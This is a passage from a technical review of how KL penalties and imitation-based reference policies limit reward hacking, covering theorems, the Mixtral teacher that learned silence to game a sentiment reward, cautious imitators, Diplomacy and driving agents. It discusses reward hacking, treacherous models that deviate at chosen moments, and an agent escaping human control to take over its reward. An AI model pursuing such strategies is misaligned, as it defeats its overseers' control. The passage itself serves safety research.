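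The strengths that worked also fit the theory only loosely. In traffic, glucose monitoring and the grid world, the best strength was about 0.2σ, which the formula justifies only if r is at least 0.98. At the strongest setting in glucose monitoring, λ = σ, the reference policy is optimal for the objective, yet the trained policies scored about −113,000, well below the reference's −72,600. The theorem can't explain that result, so the cause must be the training or the estimated divergence.

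Liu and colleagues found one such fault in ORPO, which trained its discriminator too briefly. The resulting policies still visited states and actions that the reference never did, and longer training greatly reduced this. But in the pandemic and glucose environments, they suspected that even their own discriminator might be missing rare events. An event that occurs once in a million steps will seldom appear in a batch of 40,000, the size Laidlaw and colleagues used for traffic. To keep training stable, their implementation also clips the penalty and discards the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end when it estimates the divergence. The chi-squared bound on rare harms applies to the exact divergence, not to these estimates, which are least reliable for such harms.

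Liu and colleagues also replaced the objective. Their method maximizes the true reward in the worst case, over all reward functions that have correlation r with the proxy. This gives a tighter bound:

ΔV ≥ r · ΔU − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − ΔU²)

In the earlier example with r = 0.8, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.375 to 0.46 standard deviations. The researchers chose r using the worst-case reward, which a designer can calculate, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. Their policies had better worst-case reward than ORPO's across the environments and stayed competitive on true reward.

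Sometimes no penalty strength works. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) took three policies in each of four grid worlds: a safe reference, one that exploited the proxy, and one trained on the true reward. They checked whether any penalty strength would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. With chi-squared divergence and policies that acted at random 5 percent of the time, such a strength existed in 60 percent of runs in one environment, 40 percent in another, 30 percent in a tomato-watering task and none in the fourth. In the other runs, a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the improvement.

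This test compares only three fixed policies, so a penalty might still lead to another policy that improves on the reference. But the test helps explain the good result in Laidlaw and colleagues' grid world. Their reference was a good policy with some random actions added, so training could improve it without going anywhere new.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the reference as a contrast rather than a limit, so it doesn't have to perform well. People compare its behavior with the optimized policy's, and the method uses their preferences to train a correction to the proxy.

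### Language agents that take many steps

Laidlaw and colleagues expected occupancy measures to become important for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. But they tested language models only on single responses, as did Liu and colleagues, so their results don't show how well the method works in those settings.

Applying an occupancy-measure penalty to language models requires deciding what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, each state has only one history, and the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences between action distributions. To improve on an action-based penalty, the designer has to use a coarser description of the state, such as which files exist, who has administrator rights and whether the backups are on. The penalty can then miss any harm that this description leaves out.

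Several papers apply occupancy measures to language agents for another purpose, to keep training stable. *SAT* (2026), on training teams of models, limits the KL divergence between each updated agent and its current version, and uses the resulting bound on occupancy to guarantee steady improvement. *TeamTR* (2026) bounds the shift that accumulates over a series of such updates. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares an old and a new policy within a single turn of a long task. Like the clip in PPO, these limits apply to the change from one version to the next, not to the total distance from human behavior.

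## What changes when the human policy is only a learned imitation?

Every limit described so far restricts departures from the reference policy ρ. This would also restrict departures from the trusted people if ρ copied them exactly, but a trained imitator never does. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an optimizer can exploit the difference between the imitator and the people.

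As the office example showed, a policy can match an excellent imitator exactly and still be infinitely far from the people being imitated. The paper's simplest case has two outcomes, one good and one bad. If the trusted people never choose the bad outcome but the imitator chooses it with probability 0.005, the optimized policy could choose it every time and still have a KL divergence from the imitator of only ln 200, or about 5.3 nats.

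Low imitation error limits how much probability the imitator can give to things people never do. If the error, KL(τ‖ρ), is ε, the total is at most 1 − e^(−ε), or roughly ε when ε is small. More data lowers this total, but the KL penalty for exploiting it grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. For example, if a Bayesian imitator starts out treating every rate of a bad outcome as equally likely and then sees N decisions without one, it gives the bad outcome a probability of 1/(N + 2) at the next decision. The KL penalty for choosing that outcome is about 13.8 nats after a million decisions and 20.7 after a billion, so a thousand times as much data adds only 6.9 nats.

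### Why a careful imitator leaves room for reward-seeking

That calculation assumes the next decision resembles the earlier ones. The paper's main theorem covers new situations, where past behavior is a weaker guide. It uses an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction using every computable model of the demonstrators. A model whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler models start with more weight. Bayes' rule then increases the relative weight of models that predict the recorded actions well.

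Let U be the agent's goal, and let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the office's first power cut. The proof shows that the imitator must leave some probability for the demonstrators to start maximizing U as soon as E happens:

1. Take any model of the demonstrators and build a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens. After that, it predicts that the demonstrators will follow a policy that scores above some near-optimal value v.
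2. The twin's program needs Δ extra bits to recognize E, compute U and search for the policy. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no amount of earlier data changes this ratio.
4. Every model has such a twin, so the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

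The logarithm of the density ratio can then never exceed Δ ln 2, which gives

KL(π‖ρ) ≤ Δ ln 2

This limit covers the whole remaining episode, however long it is. The imitator bases its predictions on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. Once the agent has begun to seek reward, the imitator predicts more of the same, so continuing adds little divergence. Copying the imitator until E happens uses none of the agent's divergence budget.

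The instruction to maximize a sum of rewards is short, even if carrying it out takes elaborate planning, so near-optimal reward-seeking adds few bits to Δ. The theorem doesn't show that such behavior is harmful. To argue that it is, Cohen and colleagues assume that the only way for the agent to get near-maximal reward permanently is to escape human control and take over its own reward, and that the agent is clever enough to realize this.

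The theorem's practical importance depends on Δ, whose value is not known for any real model. If the extra instructions took 100 bytes, Δ would be 800 bits and the limit about 555 nats. Budgets for short responses are far smaller, so the theorem would not show that they are unsafe, although unsafe behavior might need less than the limit. But an agent that averages 0.01 nats per token reaches 555 nats after about 55,000 tokens. This makes the result more worrying for agents that run for a long time under a per-token penalty than for chatbots that write one reply.

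A cap on density ratios, such as the one a quantilizer imposes when it ranks whole episodes, works better with an imperfect imitator because it limits rare reward-seeking as tightly as any other rare behavior.

The imitator is a smaller concern without an optimizer, because it assigns a small probability to seeking reward and would do so only that often. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, and explain why they think each one fails.

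### Why more data hardly raises the safe budget

In the theorem, showing the imitator more human behavior does little to make a larger budget safe. Extra data helps only by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that the description length of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It is eventually smaller than even the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed.

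The proof relies on the fact that reaching time step T is always unprecedented. Describing that event takes about as many bits as describing T, and some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a trillion, have very short descriptions. So however long the agent has been running, a simple new event is still to come.

This proof does not show how soon the event will come, and a real agent will never reach step ten to the power of a trillion. The paper's practical comparison to self-driving cars is more persuasive. Their developers have enormous datasets, yet the cars still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time.

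### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model then close to the state of the art. The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and the base version of Mixtral, which has only learned to predict text, writes the student's replies. Each episode lasts 256 tokens. A separate classifier rates how positive each reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the teacher receives that rating as its reward. The same base model is also the reference policy.

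The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token but found no strength that worked. The reward outweighed a weak penalty as soon as the agent found a good strategy, while a strong penalty kept the agent from ever starting to learn. They therefore designed a policy network that keeps to a KL budget for the whole episode and controls how much of the remaining budget goes to each token. This constraint is stricter than ordinary industry practice.

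With a budget of 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so the teacher could collect many such rewards in one episode, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. Most of the divergence came in the first few empty turns, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but the teacher used almost all of it trying to produce silence, and partly succeeded.

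The researchers then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The teacher's empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of each conversation came after the switch to silence. The per-token average was therefore a poor guide to behavior, since lowering it did not make the teacher more like the base model.

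GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher rated better | Less optimized teacher rated more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The base model is itself an imitation, so these results don't directly show how far the teacher moved from human behavior. Cohen and colleagues argue that it moved more than 10 nats. A policy like the teacher's could stay within 10 nats of the people behind the training data if, in at least one in about 22,000 of their conversations, a teacher kept answering a student's remarks with silence. The researchers find that rate implausibly high, which is reasonable, but they did not check it against Mixtral's training data.

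The experiment provides good evidence for one part of the theory, that reinforcement learning can find a simple behavior to which an imitator assigns low probability and make it permanent with little total KL divergence. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't test whether near-optimal behavior is simple because it is optimal, since silence is simple whatever the reward. The conversations also contained no deliberately unprecedented event, and the outcome was poor teaching rather than a loss of control. The evidence comes from six training runs, three at each KL budget, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run that earned much less reward than the others.

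### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed repair is to use a more cautious imitator as the reference. Cohen and colleagues designed one in the earlier paper *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator ranks its models of the demonstrators by current weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks a demonstrator to choose.

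Suppose two models of an office clerk remain:

| Action | Model A (weight 0.9) | Model B (weight 0.1) | Bayesian average | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File the report | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Send it to the manager | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.309 | 0.30 |
| Wipe the records | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.10 |

The Bayesian average assigns a one-in-a-thousand probability to wiping the records, which an optimizer could increase, but the cautious imitator assigns it zero probability because model A does.

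If the true model of the demonstrators is among those the imitator keeps, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. Every density ratio is then at least as large when measured from the imitator as when measured from the people, so

KL(π‖τ) ≤ KL(π‖cautious imitator)

A budget that limits divergence from the cautious imitator therefore also limits divergence from the people, and the two-outcome problem disappears. If the true model starts with weight w, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this chance is at most one in a thousand.

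The repair makes the imitator as good a reference as the people it imitates, but no better. A KL limit still only loosely constrains harms that those people cause on rare occasions.

### The cost of asking

An imitator that always asked for help would be perfectly safe and useless, so the guarantee matters only if requests become rare. Cohen and colleagues proved that if θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

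(number of actions) · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The imitator may never stop asking for help, but it must ask less often over time. In a simulated example, it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the human adviser. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or about 4 percent of the times a client wanted a recommendation. No client left the agency in any of the 20 runs.

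The theorem guarantees far less. If all the models start with equal weights, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this example. The researchers don't know whether a much better general bound exists.

They also proved that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrators acting the whole time, it stays unlikely when the imitator acts. But the bound shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the event's probability under the demonstrators, so it is weak for events that the demonstrators cause occasionally. If the demonstrators never cause the event, the imitator never does either, as long as it keeps the true model.

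Other work suggests that some requests for help are unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that, in general, a learner either asks its mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, the rate of requests can fall toward zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues obtained a similar result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) for agents that must also earn a high reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent. Their agent must be able to transfer knowledge between similar situations.

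Nobody knows how to build the cautious imitator, and this is the biggest obstacle to using it. It would have to track the weights of an enormous number of programs, and no current language model is trained in anything like this way. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities. The guarantee also requires the true demonstrators to be among the imitator's models, and a designer has to estimate w to choose α.

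An agent optimized against this reference would sometimes have to decline to act, and someone would have to be available to help. It would also give up some superhuman ability, because the best route to a good result may include steps no person would take. People can often recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, without knowing how to reach it. The paper aims for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and offers no way to reach the highest level.

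### A practical relative

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a method in the same spirit that works with existing models. The designer supplies k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The procedure draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

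If the method accepts no response in R attempts, it gives no answer. The chance that it gives a harmful response is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. For example, if each of those models produces a harmful response once in a million times and R is 10, the chance is at most one in 100,000.

The procedure again refuses to answer when the models disagree. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of acceptance, it fails to answer about 11 percent of the time with 10 attempts (R = 10). If the chance is 0.1 percent, it fails 99 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. The method also can't remove a fault that all the models share, which is a real possibility when developers train them on much the same web text.

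### Objections to the theory

Much of the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the cautious imitator, was about how often the imitator would have to ask for help. One commenter imagined N models of the demonstrator, only one of them correct, with each wrong model proposing something catastrophic at a different decision. Each request would then expose only one wrong model, so the imitator would have to ask about N times. If the true model's starting weight is as tiny as the commenter expected, N would be far too large for this to be practical.

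The post's author replied that ordinary observations rule out many wrong models at once, so the number of requests should at first grow only with the logarithm of N. The difficult cases are "treacherous" models, which predict people well and then deliberately deviate at a well-chosen moment. With these, the number of requests depends on how much weight they have compared with the true model. The commenter thought it quite possible for a treacherous model to be 100 bits shorter than the true one, which would give it 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. The author expected it to be longer, since it has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to deviate. But the commenter pointed out that a program that first derives a compact description of a person can be shorter than a direct simulation of that person. They did not settle the matter, and I see no way to do so without a method for measuring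 these lengths in real models.

Another objection was that trained neural networks are not ideal Bayesian reasoners. Others replied that Bayesian updating represents the training process, and that the problem of selecting a treacherous model arises even when the updating is Bayesian. The objector agreed this was relevant but still thought most of the danger came from the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating.

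The same gap affects the theorem about reward-seeking. Cohen and colleagues answer that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry people who build increasingly careful systems. Their argument is a good reason not to expect better prediction alone to solve the problem. But it doesn't show how much probability a particular network assigns to reward-seeking, which could be more or less than the ideal reasoner assigns.

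### What current reference policies are made of

The theory assumes that the imitator learns from trusted people. But the first stage of training a language model teaches it to predict a huge mixture of web pages, books and code, written by people whom nobody selected for good conduct. Even a perfect cautious imitation of that mixture would be only as safe as the behavior recorded in it. A reader commenting on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and preferred to specify the real goal more accurately.

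Cohen and colleagues describe the reference policies of leading models as purely predictive. That description fits their Mixtral experiment better than it fits most commercial training. Developers usually tune the predictor on selected examples of good responses before reinforcement learning, then measure the KL penalty from the tuned model. For InstructGPT in 2022, people wrote many of those examples. Tuning brings the reference policy closer to the behavior of people the developer chose, but the examples cover far fewer situations than the web text does.

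Other AI systems often write the training examples for newer models. DeepSeek, for instance, used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on text those models produced. A reference policy trained this way partly imitates systems already optimized for reward. If those systems had learned to exploit a faulty check, the reference could inherit the exploit, and a KL penalty would do little to discourage it.

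## What happens when agents are anchored to recorded human play, driving or movement?

In games, driving and robotics, the reference policy usually comes from behavior cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded human actions. This method assumes that the cloned policy will face the same kinds of situations as the people in the recordings. But the policy's own actions affect which situations it faces next, so one mistake can lead to a situation the recordings don't cover.

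### How copying errors compound

Suppose a clone errs with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, and that in the worst case everything after its first error also goes wrong. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of bad steps is then at most

ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2

A clone that makes an error once in 10,000 steps on average, and never recovers from it, would average about 0.5 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and about 50 in a task of 1,000. If it always recovered at once, it would average 0.01 and 0.1.

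In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on a clone's errors that grows with the square of the task's length, and proposed training over several episodes of interaction instead. In DAgger, a later interactive method, the clone acts, an expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and those answers are added to the training data. The clone can then learn to recover from its own mistakes, which brings the growth in errors closer to linear.

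Corrections help less when a mistake can't be undone. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, in the worst case, being able to question the expert gives no better guarantee than cloning. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, cloning from N demonstrations has a guaranteed loss of about

(number of states) · T²/N

A task twice as long therefore needs four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee.

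A driver cloned from human recordings can match them closely and still drive badly. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained one on 30 minutes of recorded driving until it matched 97 to 99 percent of the recorded actions. In unseen traffic scenes of 80 steps each, it reached its destination only 44 percent of the time and collided with another vehicle 14 percent of the time. Errors compounded over each scene, but the training data was also inaccurate. The researchers had to infer the recorded steering and acceleration from the car's positions, and replaying those inferred actions exactly took cars off the road more than 12 percent of the time.

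### Conventions in Diplomacy

Reinforcement learning can correct many of a clone's errors because the agent practices in the situations its own actions lead to. In games, it often practices against copies of itself, which is called self-play. Self-play without human data has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, but it works less well when success depends on cooperating with people.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They all move at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to guess what their allies will do.

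*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 78 percent against top human players. In the seven-player game, where an equal share is 14.3 percent, it scored 11 percent against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human data. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 percent. Even when two DORAs came from separate training runs, each scored only between 3 and 8 percent among six copies of the other. A supporting order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so a convention that works among players who share it can fail with others.

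The reward was the game score, which the researchers wanted to maximize, so this was not reward hacking. Human data was useful because it showed which conventions people follow.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built those conventions into planning with an algorithm called piKL. On each turn of Diplomacy it works as follows:

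1. A clone of human players, ρ, proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, where an action is a full set of orders.
2. A second network estimates the value Q(a) of each action, given the current predictions for the other players.
3. The algorithm computes a new policy for each player, proportional to ρ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and averages the policies.

Step 3 uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with λ in place of β. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much against six clones. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted people's orders better than a search with no anchor.

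Jacob and colleagues also proved that the policy's KL divergence from the clone is eventually at most D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward. With scores between 0 and 1, the bound is 10 nats per turn at λ = 0.1 but 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001, which rules out very little. In their chess and Go experiments, they implicitly used the opposite direction of KL divergence, and they report that the exact form was not critical for their purposes. That is reasonable for predicting common moves, but not for excluding actions that people never take.

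### Diplodocus and Cicero

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a version of piKL during self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. The clone stayed fixed throughout training. A range of values replaced the single λ, to represent players who follow human habits more or less closely.

Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, alongside DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to play well against clones of human players. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Each agent played 50 games.

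| Agent | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human anchor | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker human anchor | 26% |
| BRBot | Play against clones | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament shows a clear difference between Diplodocus and DORA but not between Diplodocus and BRBot. In a larger test against a mixed population of AI agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent, and BRBot scored 18 percent.

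Starting from a clone was not enough. An agent that began with networks trained on human games but then learned by ordinary self-play scored only 15 percent in that population, and its play moved away from human play as training went on. Keeping the anchor throughout training solves this problem.

The anchor restrained Diplodocus's own moves much less than its predictions of other players. It used λ up to 0.1 when predicting, but after the first turn it chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001. A penalty that small allows a divergence of up to 10,000 nats. Diplodocus cooperated well largely because it had a good model of people, rather than because it was unable to depart from human behavior.

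*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which played the full game with conversation and was also anchored to a clone of human play. The clone took the messages between players into account, so a promise of support changed what Cicero expected an ally to do. Cicero chose its own moves with a weaker anchor than it used to predict those of other players. In 40 online games, its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents.

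Cicero also shows that imitating people does not guarantee good conduct. Diplomacy players often lie, so a faithful copy of them would lie too. Cicero was largely honest because Bakhtin and colleagues designed it to generate its messages from the moves it actually planned to make.

### Self-play driving

Driving has a similar problem with conventions, but the reward is also incomplete. Cornelisse and Vinitsky gave each simulated car a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and nothing otherwise, and removed cars that crashed or left the road. They left rules about safe distances and other road conventions out of the reward to see whether a penalty for departing from the cloned driver would make the cars follow them.

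The cars trained by self-play in 200 traffic scenes. Single cars then drove in 10,000 unseen scenes where all the other vehicles followed recorded human paths. Cars trained without the penalty collided in 27.3 percent of cases, and those trained with it collided in 14.7 percent. The penalty also raised the share that reached their destination from 67 to 76 percent, but it increased the share that left the road from 7.0 to 9.3 percent. The clone collided about as often as the cars trained with the penalty but reached its destination far less often.

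Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, using a much faster simulator and about 63 years of simulated driving. The reward now also subtracted 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They varied the amount of recorded driving used to train the clone and again tested cars among replayed human drivers.

| Recorded driving used | Collisions the car caused | All collisions | Left the road |
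|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of recorded driving cut the car's at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data added little. A system trained only to imitate 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6 percent of scenes. It scored highest on a standard measure of driving realism but was not the safest.

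The anchor also corrected a side effect of the reward. The training method discounts later rewards, so arriving early is worth more than arriving late, and the cars trained without an anchor drove very fast. They finished their trips in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the anchored cars. The change in speed at impact was above 15 miles per hour, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, in 23 percent of the unanchored cars' collisions and 2 percent of the anchored cars' collisions.

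This is evidence that human data can fill gaps in a reward, but the test was mild. The designers' reward still penalized crashes, and it had no flaw that rewarded dangerous driving, unlike the average-speed reward that led Laidlaw and colleagues' cars to block the on-ramps. Cornelisse and Vinitsky say it isn't clear whether the KL penalty can make up for missing parts of a reward.

Both driving studies penalize KL(ρ‖π), which adds little penalty for actions the reference policy never takes. The penalty encourages ordinary driving but does little to prevent a rare, highly rewarded exploit. The anchored cars also learned not to copy many of the clone's mistakes. This helps when the reward is right, but a faulty reward could override the clone's good habits in the same way.

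The tests have other limits. Replayed drivers can't brake or swerve in response to the anchored cars, and neither study tested the cars alongside live human drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues found that the anchored cars caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 percent of the time in the 200 most difficult interactive scenes. Both studies also took their demonstrations from the autonomous vehicle that made the recordings, because its path was the most accurately measured. They treat this as human driving, but if software controlled the vehicle for some of it, the anchor is partly based on the software's driving.

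Cornelisse and colleagues describe a separate 2025 system, SPACeR, that also anchored self-play driving to a learned model. Its anchor was a large model trained on all 500,000 scenes in the Waymo dataset. Because the system also replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists during training, it is hard to tell how much of its human-like driving came from the anchor and how much from practicing around recorded people.

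### Overconfidence away from the demonstrations

Many other projects have used human data to make learning faster. AlphaStar, which reached expert human level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, started from a clone of human players and was trained with a KL penalty for departing from it. According to Jacob and colleagues, this was meant to help exploration and preserve a variety of strategies. In robotics, starting from a clone can likewise spare an agent from learning by trial and error how to grasp a door handle.

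Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that this can go badly wrong. A robot's actions are continuous quantities such as forces, so its policy commonly gives a normal distribution for each one, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the clone's distribution has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the divergence is

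KL(π‖ρ) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − ½

The clone's variance, σ₀², is in the denominator. Suppose the two means differ by 0.5 and σ is 0.1. The divergence is 12.5 nats if σ₀ is also 0.1, but about 1,300 nats if σ₀ is 0.01.

Cloning trains the network to fit the demonstrations but does not directly constrain its predictions elsewhere. In the networks that Rudner and colleagues examined, the predicted variance shrank toward zero away from the demonstrations, where the clone had the least basis for its predictions. The penalty therefore pulled the agent strongly toward actions that were often bad there.

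To check that the variance was the cause, they fixed a clone's mean actions, which achieved 60 percent of the best possible performance, and changed only its variance. As they lowered the variance, the penalty and the size of the training updates exploded, and performance stalled or collapsed. Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem, because the clone's variance still did not indicate where its predictions were unreliable.

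To fix this, they replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases each prediction on its similarity to the recorded examples. Its variance grows as situations become less like the demonstrations, which weakens the penalty. With 25 demonstrations of a simulated robot hand opening a door, an agent anchored to this model reached a 90 percent success rate within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the strongest earlier method, needed four times as many. In another test on the same task, the researchers gave every clone the same mean actions and changed only how it estimated variance. Success reached nearly 100 percent with the Gaussian process's estimates and at most 20 percent with those from neural networks.

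The main drawback was the extra computation. On one simulated running task, training with 15 recorded demonstrations of 1,000 steps each took about 47 seconds per round instead of 12. Using only one demonstration worked just as well on that task and cut the time to 16 seconds.

The neural-network estimates that failed included ensembles of separately trained networks. Such an ensemble could also serve as the set of models in Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator. If the networks all confidently predict the same bad action in an unfamiliar situation, their agreement isn't evidence that a person would take it.

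In unfamiliar situations, the cautious imitator asks for help, whereas Rudner and colleagues' Gaussian process loosens the penalty and encourages the agent to explore. Their experiments measured learning speed in a simulator with a correct reward, where exploration helps. If the reward were faulty, the agent would have the most freedom in unfamiliar situations, where its designers had the least reason to trust the score.

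## Does conservative learning from fixed data guard against a wrong reward?

The game-playing and driving agents could practice in simulation as often as their designers liked. In medicine or industry, trial and error may be too expensive or dangerous, so an agent may have to learn from existing records alone. This is called offline reinforcement learning, and its conservative methods keep the agent close to what the records contain. Researchers designed these methods to cope with missing data. They also act as a safety constraint against exploits that never occur in the records, but they offer little protection when the reward is wrong about behavior that the records do contain.

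### Why missing data leads to overestimates

Many offline methods learn a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. For each recorded step, they move Q(s, a) toward

r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the new policy would take there. If nobody in the records took a′ in s′, the value of that action is a guess, and the guess feeds into the values of earlier actions. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this extrapolation error.

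Some estimates of an action's value are too high and others too low, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will favor overrated actions. An agent that can act in the world will try an overrated action, get a poor result and correct its estimate, but an offline agent learns only from fixed data and can't test the action.

Suppose a company has records of 1,000 replies to complaints, each scored by a customer. For any one kind of reply, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.

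| Reply | Times recorded | True average score | Standard error of the recorded average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard apology | 900 | 5 | 0.13 |
| Refund | 99 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Joke | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The one recorded joke has about a 23 percent chance of looking better than a refund. If it does, a system that picks the highest recorded average will answer every complaint with a joke. If there are 20 different replies as bad as the joke, and each is tried once, there is over a 99 percent chance that at least one looks better than a refund.

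Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same records at the same time, but only the first agent's actions generated those records. The second agent did much worse in every trial. In another, an agent that learned from a million steps of expert behavior soon switched to actions the expert didn't take, because it overestimated their value, and failed to learn the task.

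### Three ways to be conservative

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which restricts the agent to actions resembling those in the records. In each state it works as follows:

1. A generative model, trained on the records, proposes n likely actions.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal slightly to raise its estimated value.
3. The agent takes the proposal with the highest estimated value.

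Without the adjustment in step 2, this would be best-of-n sampling for single actions, and no action could become more than n times as likely as under the generative model. A sequence of actions could still become far more than n times as likely, as with a quantilizer that ranks each decision separately. BCQ also trains two value networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which discourages the agent from entering unfamiliar states.

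Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in deterministic environments with finitely many states, a simple version of BCQ does at least as well as the recorded behavior when starting from any recorded state. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adapted BCQ to Atari video games, where it outperformed earlier algorithms that had done worse than the policy that produced the data.

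Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a single extra term could work about as well as more elaborate methods with less than half the computation. They started from TD3, an algorithm whose policy π(s) outputs one action for each state, and added a behavior cloning term. The result, TD3+BC, minimizes the average over the records of

−λQ(s, π(s)) + (π(s) − a)²

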